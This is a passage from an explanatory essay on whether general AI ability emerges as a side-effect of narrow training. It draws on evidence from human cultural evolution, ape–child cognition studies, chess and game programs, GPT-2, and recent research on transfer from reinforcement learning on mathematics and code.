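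Ngo is not fully convinced by this explanation, because other kinds of helpful behaviour face the same obstacles and have evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. If a little culture would have been even more valuable to chimpanzees than the help they already give one another, it is odd that it never appeared. He still gives this explanation the most weight, and he can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

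The explanation from complexity resembles Shah's example of the student. Human infants are very good at learning language. If that skill depended on earlier selection for general cognitive abilities, it might have been very hard for chimpanzees to acquire. Ngo counts this as evidence for fast takeoff, although Shah used a similar pattern to argue the opposite.

### The effect of copying errors

Culture might become useful abruptly because a small improvement in copying can make a skill last much longer. Suppose somebody invents a method of making fire, and each person who knows it teaches one other, who learns it correctly with probability *p*. The expected number of people who ever know the method, counting the inventor, is 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 90 per cent, the expected chain is 10 people long. At 95 per cent it is 20, and at 99 per cent it is 100, so halving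 the error rate doubles the chain. A species that copies badly gains much less from the same five-point improvement, since going from 50 to 55 per cent lengthens the chain only from 2 people to about 2.2. Longer chains give people more time to improve a method before they lose it.

This formula is steep but has no threshold. One appears if each person teaches two others. When learners succeed 45 per cent of the time, each generation has on average 0.9 times as many experts as the one before, and a population of 100 experts shrinks to less than one after 50 generations. At 55 per cent, the multiplier is 1.1 and the population grows to more than 11,000. Similarly, the biologist Kevin Laland writes, in a book quoted in Econlib's *The Social Learning Animal*, that slightly more accurate social learning will turn short-lived habits into "virtually immortal" ones.

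Using formal models, Lewis and Laland conclude in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012) that accurate copying is the main driver of cumulative culture, the kind in which each generation builds on the last. Combining and modifying existing traits matters less, and inventing entirely new ones seems not to matter. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, add that exact imitation may not be the best way to preserve a skill where conditions vary, because a learner who copies partly by trial and error may end up with a more reliable version.

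*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation whose results depend heavily on the starting conditions. If the animals already learned from one another, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy passed 85 per cent. If most of them began by learning alone, which is more plausible, accuracy had to be close to 100 per cent. The simulation is deliberately biased against social learning, so these figures may be too high. Related models contain a fitness valley, where the first steps towards relying on culture leave an animal worse off.

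Natural selection tends not to cross a fitness valley because it removes changes that lower fitness, much as the funders in the two-route model undo any move that lowers the score. A research team can cross one deliberately by funding a method that does worse at first. This supports Christiano's claim that engineers need not repeat evolution's path, provided they know where the method will lead.

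### Apes and toddlers

If culture explains most of the gap, then young children should reason about objects much as apes do, but be far better at learning from other people. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. Under what they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans are born with special skills for learning from their group, and children use these to acquire most of the other abilities that set adults apart from apes. The hypothesis implies that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills, though the study did not test this. The rival hypothesis is that humans have greater general intelligence, in which case children should beat apes by about the same margin at everything.

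The team gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using tools. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on two of the tasks:

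| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

In one of the copying problems, food was inside a tube. The apes bit the tube or tried to break it, while the children followed the experimenter's method, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

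The equal scores on physical tasks are less surprising given that the researchers chose children of an age at which physical skills roughly match a chimpanzee's, as Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports. The children's social skills were already far ahead at that age, which is more informative. The children also did better than both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctive human ability may be a broader one of understanding invisible causes, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to the general mechanism Yudkowsky has in mind.

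Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, reject comparing the children with the apes altogether. The children in such studies had grown up among people who point, show things and hand them over, while most of the apes had grown up in institutions. The apes also faced the experimenter from inside a cage. In this study the apes were between 3 and 21 years old, so none was the same age as the children. Leavens had earlier re-examined a different study, which tested whether children and apes could use a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. The children did better on average, but the two apes that people had raised from an early age did about as well as the children.

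Herrmann and colleagues anticipated some of this. They report no sign from earlier work with the same social tasks that apes do better with a partner of their own species, and the apes' boldness in new situations did not predict their social scores. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compares orphaned apes with apes raised by their mothers and finds no difference on social tasks. But none of this tests what happens when an ape is raised like a human child. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* concludes that early relationships strongly affect apes' social skills. The size of the social gap is therefore uncertain, and some of the gap probably comes from upbringing.

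Later results with other animals raise a different doubt, about whether the tests can detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that they did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Perhaps apes are no cleverer than monkeys and ravens in these respects. But the tests may also be too easy or too coarse to detect a difference in general intelligence, and if so, they could have missed one between chimpanzees and children too.

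Other evidence suggests that groups can become more capable without any change in their members' brains. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews experiments in which chains of people pass on paper aeroplanes, hand-axes or baskets. The products are more likely to improve from one link to the next when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger. People can improve something without understanding why it works, as long as they copy the successful versions.

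Culture can't be the whole explanation. Apes raised by humans have had years of contact with human culture, and none has learned engineering. Selection for social learning may also have made individuals cleverer. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared two species of orangutan living in zoos in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. If sociability is the cause, selection for one ability raised another, as premise 3 requires. But a comparison of only two species is very weak evidence.

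### What each reading implies for premise 4

Christiano and Shah can accept premise 4 as a description of human evolution, in which general ability jumped without being the target. But on their reading, the example applies to AI only while premise 1 is true. When premise 1 is false, human evolution isn't evidence for either a jump or smooth progress, because it shows how an untargeted quality behaved. Christiano has to rely on the record of other technologies to argue for smooth progress.

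Yudkowsky's reading supports the conclusion of premise 4, but for a different reason. If the jump came from the way possible minds are arranged, a similar jump is as much a threat to a project that aims at generality as to one that doesn't. This also assumes that researchers will reach a similar step before other methods have taken them most of the way. Yudkowsky grants that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small corrections, may follow a more gradual path than evolution did.

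If Ngo is right that culture was of little use until other skills were in place, aiming at usefulness would not prevent a sudden jump in AI, because engineers would see little benefit from a similar ability until it was nearly complete. But he also points out that an animal has to manage every part of its life by itself, while people can supply what an AI system lacks. A partial ability that would be useless to a chimpanzee could therefore be worth paying for in an AI system, and engineers would have a reason to improve it early.

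On the cultural reading, individual brains may have improved only moderately, while the knowledge available to each person grew enormously. Developers train language models on a vast store of human writing from the beginning, so these systems can't repeat the step from having no such store to having one. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects the inference from human evolution to a sudden gain in AI capabilities. In the argument he criticizes, evolution built brains that improved much faster than evolution could improve them, and AI training will do the same. AI systems could still make a cultural jump by passing on what they have learned to one another. A computer can copy a trained network exactly, without the errors that make people lose skills when they copy one another.

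## Which narrow tasks can be solved without general ability

Human ancestors became more generally able while natural selection favored only success in leaving descendants. Premise 3 is that work on narrow tasks will have a similar result in AI. Researchers have worked on such tasks since the 1950s, and for most of that time their work produced narrow programs.

A task can be done well either with a method that works only on that task or with an ability that is also useful elsewhere. Suppose a hotel needs a receptionist for its Portuguese guests. One candidate has memorized replies to the 200 sentences these guests say most often, while another speaks Portuguese. The first was much quicker to train, and in an ordinary week the manager may not notice the difference. But only the second can help a guest who asks whether the insulin in his minibar is still safe to use after last night's power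 cut.

Work on a task produces general ability as a side-effect only if methods like the list of sentences stop working. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes Friedberg, an early machine learning researcher, who described the same choice in 1958. He wrote that to get a machine to translate, practise a profession or direct an organisation, people must either understand the activity exactly enough to tell the machine what to do, or develop a machine that doesn't need to be told. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he thinks the first way can work in a narrow domain, where a system can memorise enough rules of thumb. He thinks a system needs something more if it has to cope with a wide range of situations, act over a long period, or learn from very little data.

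An AI-complete task is one that no system could do well without general ability. Anyone who succeeded at such a task would have built general ability, even if that wasn't their goal. But people have been bad at telling which tasks are AI-complete.

### Chess

Chess was once a leading candidate for a task that would require general ability. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first chess programs in the late 1950s, and in 1958 they suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. In 1973 Newell still listed general abilities that people use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning.

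Inferring general ability from skill at chess was reasonable when the players were human. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities they could have applied to other things. Chollet points out that the inference fails for a machine, because the intelligence behind its moves may belong to the people who built it.

Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, is a clear example of a machine that solved a narrow task without general ability. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain in *Deep Blue* how they made it. The machine searched through sequences of moves and replies, scored the position at the end of each, and chose the move that led to the best position if both sides played well. It had 480 chips designed only for chess, and in its longer searches during the match it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. In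 three minutes it could check every line to a depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and follow some lines much further.

The number for each position came from about 8,000 features of the board, most of which the team had created and weighted by hand. A rook is normally worth more on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in its way. One table gave a rook about half that extra value if the pawn in front of it might capture an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues consider this rule critical to the second game of the match.

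Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue by four points to two in 1996. The team decided the machine already searched well enough, and spent most of the time before the rematch improving how it evaluated positions. They raised the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly to address weaknesses exposed in the 1996 games. They also more than doubled the number of chips. Grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions by hand, and statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games biased the machine towards moves that strong players had favoured.

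A table of rook values has no use outside chess. Looking ahead is more general, but Deep Blue could rely on it because a chess position offers only a few dozen legal moves. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, made this point about chess programs in a passage quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki. Someone running a company has no short list of legal moves to work through. Chollet concludes that researchers had learned how to build a chess machine, and that neither the machine nor the knowledge was useful beyond similar board games.

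People worked on chess for four decades and reached their goal without general ability, so chess is not AI-complete. Simon's forecast was 30 years too early, but chess still required only search and a great deal of chess knowledge.

### AlphaZero

Twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, DeepMind replaced the handmade chess knowledge with learning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that starts with only the rules of the game. For each position, its neural network estimates how promising each move is and how the game will end. A search uses these estimates to decide which lines to explore. AlphaZero plays against itself, at first almost at random. Training then adjusts the network so that its predictions come closer to the actual results and its preferred moves come closer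 to those the search chose. The improved network makes the search stronger, so the next games provide better training data.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the rest, examining 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. Against Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), it won 90 games and lost eight. It also won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program. Training was fast partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated the practice games.

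AlphaZero played chess, shogi and Go well, but none of its three trained systems had general ability. The team trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that had learned chess could not play shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong, but only the training method carried over between games, and people had to apply it to each one.

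The method offers some support for premise 3, because DeepMind first developed it for Go and it then worked for chess. Silver and colleagues had to remove two features of the Go version, though. It rotated and reflected each board position to get eight training examples from one, which doesn't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction. It also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. After these changes, they used nearly the same settings for all three games. They describe programs that learn for themselves from first principles as a long-standing ambition of AI. They were therefore aiming for a general method, so premise 1 does not describe their work.

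AI Impacts left open whether AlphaZero was a jump, and whether anyone had cared before about playing many games with one system. Chollet mentions a public competition in which programs had to play games they had not seen before, so at least a few people were interested. AI Impacts would expect more jumps around AGI if recent progress in AI turned out to include a substantial jump on a measure people had already been working on. It adds that a single case, among so many areas of AI, would not raise that expectation much, or give any reason to expect a jump in any other particular area.

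DeepMind later built MuZero, which learned Atari video games as well as board games. In his published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that MuZero and GPT-3 both had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought MuZero was better than a chimpanzee at a wide variety of Atari games but less deeply general, because it had learned a very large number of shallow patterns.

### Buying skill with knowledge and data

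Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like on any fixed task without making it any better at dealing with new ones. They can do this by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's makers did, or by supplying training data.

To show how data can do this, he imagines a program that stores situations together with a good response to each. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and gives the same response. With a dense enough store, this program could play any video game, because its developers can generate as much gameplay as they need. Each addition to the store raises the program's score but makes it no better at anything unlike what it has stored.

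Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

A test of many tasks has the same weakness if developers know the tasks in advance, since they can prepare for each one. Chollet concludes that a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what a system already knew and how much practice it had. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, expresses doubt that this efficiency is all we ordinarily mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. Premise 3 requires only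 the weaker claim that a system can score highly on a known task yet have very little ability on new ones.

Taken literally, Chollet's argument implies that no fixed task is AI-complete, and that premise 3 is false unless researchers happen to choose the general way of doing a task. But the argument relies on unlimited knowledge or unlimited data, and no developer has either. Chollet himself mentions driving, where one team found that 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn by plain imitation. A developer who cares only about the score has a reason to build general ability if it would cost less than the special-purpose method. Whether a task is AI-complete therefore depends partly on price, and can change as data and computing power get cheaper.

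Chollet argues that anyone who sets a fixed objective will get shortcuts, so researchers who want general ability have to aim at it directly. Christiano's conclusion is similar, but he thinks people will aim at general ability because it is useful.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since Chollet accepts that human minds evolved to solve specific problems in specific environments. He answers that evolution necessarily favours adaptability. Human bodies, he says, evolved for running on the savanna but can also swim across lakes and play basketball. Survival is a single target, but an animal whose surroundings keep changing can't have a fixed response ready for every situation, so adaptability helps it survive. An AI optimised for a single score might also become adaptable if the score covers enough variety.

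### Predicting the next word

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a neural network trained only to predict the next word of a text. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that after training on 8 million web pages, GPT-2 had some ability to answer questions, summarise and translate.

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Its penalty is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is one bit if *p* was one half, and three bits if *p* was one eighth. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its average penalty.

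A network learning to predict text improves most easily by learning common words and grammar, which help almost everywhere. Once it has learned these, much of the remaining error comes from words that take harder skills to predict. After "the French word for cheese is", a model that has learned some French will predict the next word better than one that hasn't. If a page gives the price of one ticket and is about to give the price of two, being able to double a number helps. On the last page of a detective story, having followed the plot helps. Nobody has to list these skills or test them separately, because each reduces the same prediction error.

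Memorising answers works for only some of these words. There are 810,000 ways to pair one three-digit number with another, and most of the possible sums will never appear in the training text. A network that has learned to add can handle all of them, and uses less of its limited capacity than it would by memorising them. Some knowledge also helps with many kinds of text, so a model that has learned what cheese is can use this in recipes, translations and answers to questions. Training on varied text therefore favours methods that work beyond a single case, though it does not guarantee that the network will find them.

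A skill can matter a great deal to users but hardly affect the score. Suppose one word in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and the model's probability for the right answer rises from 10 per cent to 90. The penalty on each of those words falls from 3.32 bits to 0.15, but the average over all words falls by only about 0.003 bits, so the score would barely change, as in the two-route model.

GPT-2 beat the previous records on several language tests without training on their data. On one of them, which asks for the last word of a passage, it reduced perplexity from 99 to 8.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing between. OpenAI puts human perplexity at one or two. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 got 70.7 per cent right. The previous record was 63.7 per cent, and people get at least 92 per cent.

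Translation was GPT-2's least likely skill, because OpenAI had filtered out web pages that were not in English. About 10 megabytes of French remained, according to a reader's notes on the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, or one part in 4,000 of the 40 gigabytes the model learned from. To get a translation, the researchers showed GPT-2 a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version. They then gave it an English sentence with nothing after the equals sign, and GPT-2 continued the pattern.

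GPT-2 was far behind the specialised systems of the time at translation, question answering and summarising, so a developer who wanted only a good translator in 2019 would still have built a system just for translation. GPT-3, a larger model that OpenAI trained in the same basic way, could also do simple arithmetic with small numbers.

### Was the target narrow?

Next-word prediction is a narrow task in the sense that it has its own, very simple measure of success, but the text to be predicted can be varied. OpenAI attributes GPT-2's abilities to the diversity of its training data, which contained natural examples of many different tasks. Training it to predict the next word in 8 million weather bulletins would have produced little general ability.

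OpenAI had also wanted something general. According to a summary of the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2022), machine-learning systems were brittle "narrow experts", and the researchers were interested in creating more general ones. They chose next-word prediction partly for this reason, though they did not know how general the resulting system would be. OpenAI calls some of the results "surprising", but explains them on the grounds that tasks such as translation are part of predicting language in general. It expected performance to improve further with more data and computing power, and notes that others had published similar ideas.

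GPT-2's skills were a side-effect of its training target, but its researchers intended them. Premise 1 therefore holds for the training target but not for the researchers' goals, so GPT-2 fits Ngo's version of the side-effect argument better than the original.

It is less clear how general the result was. On Chollet's account, OpenAI might simply have trained many skills into GPT-2 at once, since the training text contained examples of all of them. GPT-2's failures fit this reading. It wrote reasonable passages about half the time on subjects common in its data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but could do badly on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water. A model could evidently set records at predicting text without understanding much about fire, so predicting text at the level researchers had reached in 2019 did not require general ability and was not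 AI-complete.

Ngo doubts that the line between recognising patterns and reasoning is so sharp. He told Filan that AGI will certainly need real reasoning, but that people underrate how much of human thought is pattern matching, as when a scientist uses a metaphor from another field. Explicit reasoning may itself be a kind of pattern matching, in which a person recognises good justifications. If so, a system could gradually become able to reason by learning more patterns, without anyone needing to add reasoning as a separate part.

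Later results have weakened Chollet's case against neural networks, though not necessarily his general argument. In 2019 he thought the evidence showed that neural networks could handle only situations close to their training data, and he proposed a set of abstract puzzles, ARC, as a fairer test of general ability. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5 per cent on the first version, using a great deal of computing power. By Chollet's reasoning, the score does not settle how general the model is, because developers have known the form of these puzzles for years and can train for them. But the score is hard to reconcile with his 2019 comparison of neural networks to a program that looks up the nearest stored example.

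### Ngo's two routes to AGI

Ngo describes two ways AI might come to do most of what people do. On the task-based route, developers train a separate system for each task. He compares this to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but needs a different appliance designed for each job. On the generalisation-based route, a system learns from some tasks and then takes on new ones with little or no further training. His examples are the game-playing programs of the time for the first route and GPT-2 and GPT-3 for the second. He thinks the difference is one of degree. For example, AlphaZero learned by playing itself but could beat opponents with other styles of play, which might count as a very small amount of generalisation.

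He expects the task-based route to achieve a lot wherever there is plenty of data. He thinks it might automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics, and he was confident that it would produce better-than-human self-driving cars well before the other route did. If he is right, much valuable work is not AI-complete, and people could automate it without producing general ability.

Ngo gives running a company as an example of a job where training directly on the task would fail. A chief executive has to choose a strategy, hire people and write speeches, and each decision depends on the firm's history, its rivals and the state of the world. Developers can't simulate all of this, and there are far too few chief executives to learn from, since reinforcement learning can take billions of steps even on much simpler tasks. Ngo does not rule out that direct training could succeed with enormous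 effort, but he thinks systems that generalise from other tasks will be able to do the job long before anyone could make that effort.

Developers on this route would train a system on tasks with plentiful data, even tasks very different from the work they want done, hoping it learns skills it can use elsewhere. They would be deliberately trying to bring about what premise 3 describes. Whether this works depends on how much a system trained on one set of tasks improves at others. Developers can now test this with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

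## What training on mathematics and code does to other abilities

Developers now train language models much as Ngo described. They take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on mathematics problems and programming exercises. If premise 3 is right, a model that improves at these should also improve at other tasks, such as planning deliveries or answering medical questions. Researchers call it transfer when training on some tasks improves performance on others.

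### How the training works

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks repeats a short cycle many times. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), each cycle starts with 512 problems, and the model writes 16 answers to each. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

A program then marks every answer 1 or 0. For a mathematics problem, it compares the model's final answer, which must be in a set format, with the correct one. For a programming exercise, it runs the model's code, which must pass every test case. Answers to science questions vary too much in wording for this, so a small second model checks whether they match the correct answer.

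Finally, the training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers that passed more probable and answers that failed less probable. A common method called GRPO bases the adjustment on how far each answer's mark is from the average mark for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 answers pass, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every mark equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

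In training on mathematics and code, the model is scored mainly on its final answer and isn't shown how to reason. Any habit that produces more correct answers, such as checking a sum or trying a second approach, therefore becomes more frequent. These habits could also be useful in other fields, which is the main reason to expect the training to improve other abilities.

This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If it has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, at least one of 16 answers will be correct about 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.2 per cent of the time if its chance is 0.01 per cent. Cheng and colleagues therefore removed problems that a strong model never solved in 16 tries. They also removed those that a weak model solved at least 15 times.

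The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict worked solutions from another source, often a stronger model. This is like a student copying out solutions, whereas reinforcement learning is more like doing the exercises and checking the answers at the back of the book.

### From logic puzzles to competition mathematics

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a model on a single kind of puzzle and then tested it on mathematics. The puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Anna says "Ben and I are both knaves", for example, she can't be a knight, so she is lying, and Ben must be a knight. The team used fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders, and a model from the Qwen family with 7 billion weights. (Qwen is a series of models from the Chinese company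 Alibaba that anyone can download.)

The model's average score on the puzzles rose from 19 to 89 per cent. On puzzles with eight islanders, more than in any it had trained on, its score rose from 1 to 67 per cent. Its scores also rose, in relative terms, by 125 per cent on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and by 38 per cent on the easier AMC. A rise from 4 correct answers in 100 to 9, for example, would be a relative gain of 125 per cent.

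The improvement was gradual. Over the first thousand training steps, the average answer grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,000, and words such as "check" and "verify" slowly became more common. Xie and colleagues looked for an "aha moment", a step at which complex reasoning suddenly appeared, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The model already showed some reflection and checking by the tenth step.

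The model was given no mathematics during this training, so its gain looks like a good example of premise 3, but transfer to mathematics is unusually easy to find in Qwen models. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model gained about 20 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning scores rose even when the marks were random or known to be wrong, and this effect was strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. Since random marks can't teach mathematics, some of the gain in *Logic-RL* may come from mathematical skill that the model already had and that almost any further training would have brought out.

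### From mathematics to other fields

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether gains in mathematics transfer to other fields. They first examined more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred more than those trained on worked solutions, whatever their size or family.

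Those models differed in many ways, so the team then ran a controlled experiment. They took one Qwen model with 14 billion weights and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on worked solutions from a larger model, keeping only solutions with the right answer. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on three groups of four tests:

| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Worked solutions |
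|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Other language tasks | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores for those tasks average 51.0. Even so, training only on mathematics raised scores outside mathematics by 21 points, which seems to strongly support premise 3.

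Most of that gain comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Scores rose by 15 points in graduate-level science, 11 in programming and fewer than 3 on medical questions. A third copy, trained on shorter worked solutions, gained only about 5 points in mathematics but still reached 69.3 on planning, so a large gain in planning doesn't require a large gain in mathematics. The model before this training may have done badly on planning partly because it didn't answer in the required format, and any of this training might have corrected that.

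The same problem affects the team's measure, the transferability index, which divides the average relative gain in other fields by the average relative gain in mathematics. Because the gains are relative, a test on which the original model did very badly can dominate the average. Planning accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gain in other reasoning, and a conversational question-answering test accounts for a similar share of the gain in other language tasks. The improvements in science and programming are better evidence of transfer, since the model was already fairly good at both.

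Huan and colleagues also examined why the copy trained on worked solutions became much worse at ordinary language tasks. They had each model write a resignation email and compared its word choices with those the original model would most likely have made. Reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of only 14 tokens, compared with 158 for training on worked solutions, which had also introduced words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long mathematical argument. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so the training mostly adjusts how often it does things it could already do.

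Other experiments with mathematics found less transfer. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a model's mathematics scores rose throughout training, while its average score in other fields stayed slightly below where it had started. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than training on worked solutions did, but that gains outside mathematics were limited.

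The effect also depends on the original model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same mathematics training shifted scores on many other tasks in opposite directions for a Qwen model and a model from Google's Gemma family. Adding programming exercises to the Qwen model's training improved its programming, but not its performance on every task. A developer who knows only that training raised a model's mathematics scores therefore can't predict how it affected the model's other abilities.

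### Which fields gain from training elsewhere

Cheng and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They collected problems in six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (working out what a piece of code will do without running it) and questions about tables. They made copies of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, trained each copy on 3,000 problems from a single field, and tested it on all six.

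The Qwen models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other fields, but they improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they had trained on them directly. The researchers hypothesize that training in another field could bring out the models' knowledge of mathematics, code and science because their original training included a great deal of all three. They didn't vary the original training to test this. *When Domains Interact* found the same pattern in a different Qwen model, which improved at logic and puzzles mainly when it trained on them.

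Training in other fields improved scores on easy tests of mathematics and programming, but it helped much less on hard ones such as the AIME. It made almost no difference on Chollet's ARC puzzles.

Training on harder problems could also make transfer worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on difficult mathematics, it scored 5.9 points higher on the AIME than a copy trained on a mixture of easy and difficult problems, but 9.2 points lower on an easy programming test.

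The results are more striking for zebra puzzles, in which a solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house and owns which pet. Models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored about 1 per cent or less. The team's own models, trained on all six fields including these puzzles, scored 39 and 45 per cent. A model trained on the mixture also usually did about as well in each field as one that had specialised in it. The easiest way to get a broader model was therefore to train it on more fields, which aims at breadth directly.

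Experiments with pictures support the same conclusion. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one category of visual task and measured improvement on the others. Training on geometry transferred least, and slightly lowered scores on tasks that require following a procedure step by step. A likely reason is that geometry rewarded reading off an answer directly, the kind of shortcut Chollet warned about.

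Training on checkable tasks might also be a poor way to improve a model at tasks without a single correct answer, such as giving advice. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared marks from a program with scores from a reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is. Training on ordinary conversation with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. When a program gave the marks, performance on open-ended tasks levelled off, whatever questions the model practised on. The tests covered single answers from fairly small models, so they don't rule out better results on long projects or with larger systems. But if this result holds more widely, training in the fields that are easiest to mark is unlikely to produce the general ability that premise 3 requires.

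### New rules for an old task

A model can also fail to transfer between two versions of the same task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. They also trained a model to follow street directions that used compass points, then tested the model with instructions such as "left" and "slightly right".

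The team used a Llama model from Meta with 11 billion weights, first fine-tuning it to follow the format. Further reinforcement learning raised its score under the new rules from 11.5 to 15 per cent in the card game, and its share of correct steps in the street task from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent. Further training on worked solutions instead lowered these scores to 3.4 and 1.3 per cent, so in the street task a model that had done well with compass points could barely use left and right.

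Reinforcement learning also worked better on unfamiliar pictures. After practising on routes in New York, the model completed 77.8 per cent of routes in other cities around the world, up from 16.7 per cent. But following routes in another city is still the same task, so the experiment gives no evidence that practice at street directions helps with cards or less similar tasks.

Two later papers dispute the claim in the Chu paper's title that fine-tuning merely memorises. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that scores in other fields first fell during training on long worked solutions, then recovered and improved, so an experiment that stopped early would show only the fall. The scores also depended on the quality of the solutions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons used fewer sample answers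 for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. When the numbers were equal, fine-tuning transferred about as well. The variety and quality of the training data may therefore matter more than the method.

### What the base model could already do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics, makes a model more likely to produce reasoning that the base model (the model before this training) would sometimes have produced anyway. In their view, the training generally doesn't create new abilities.

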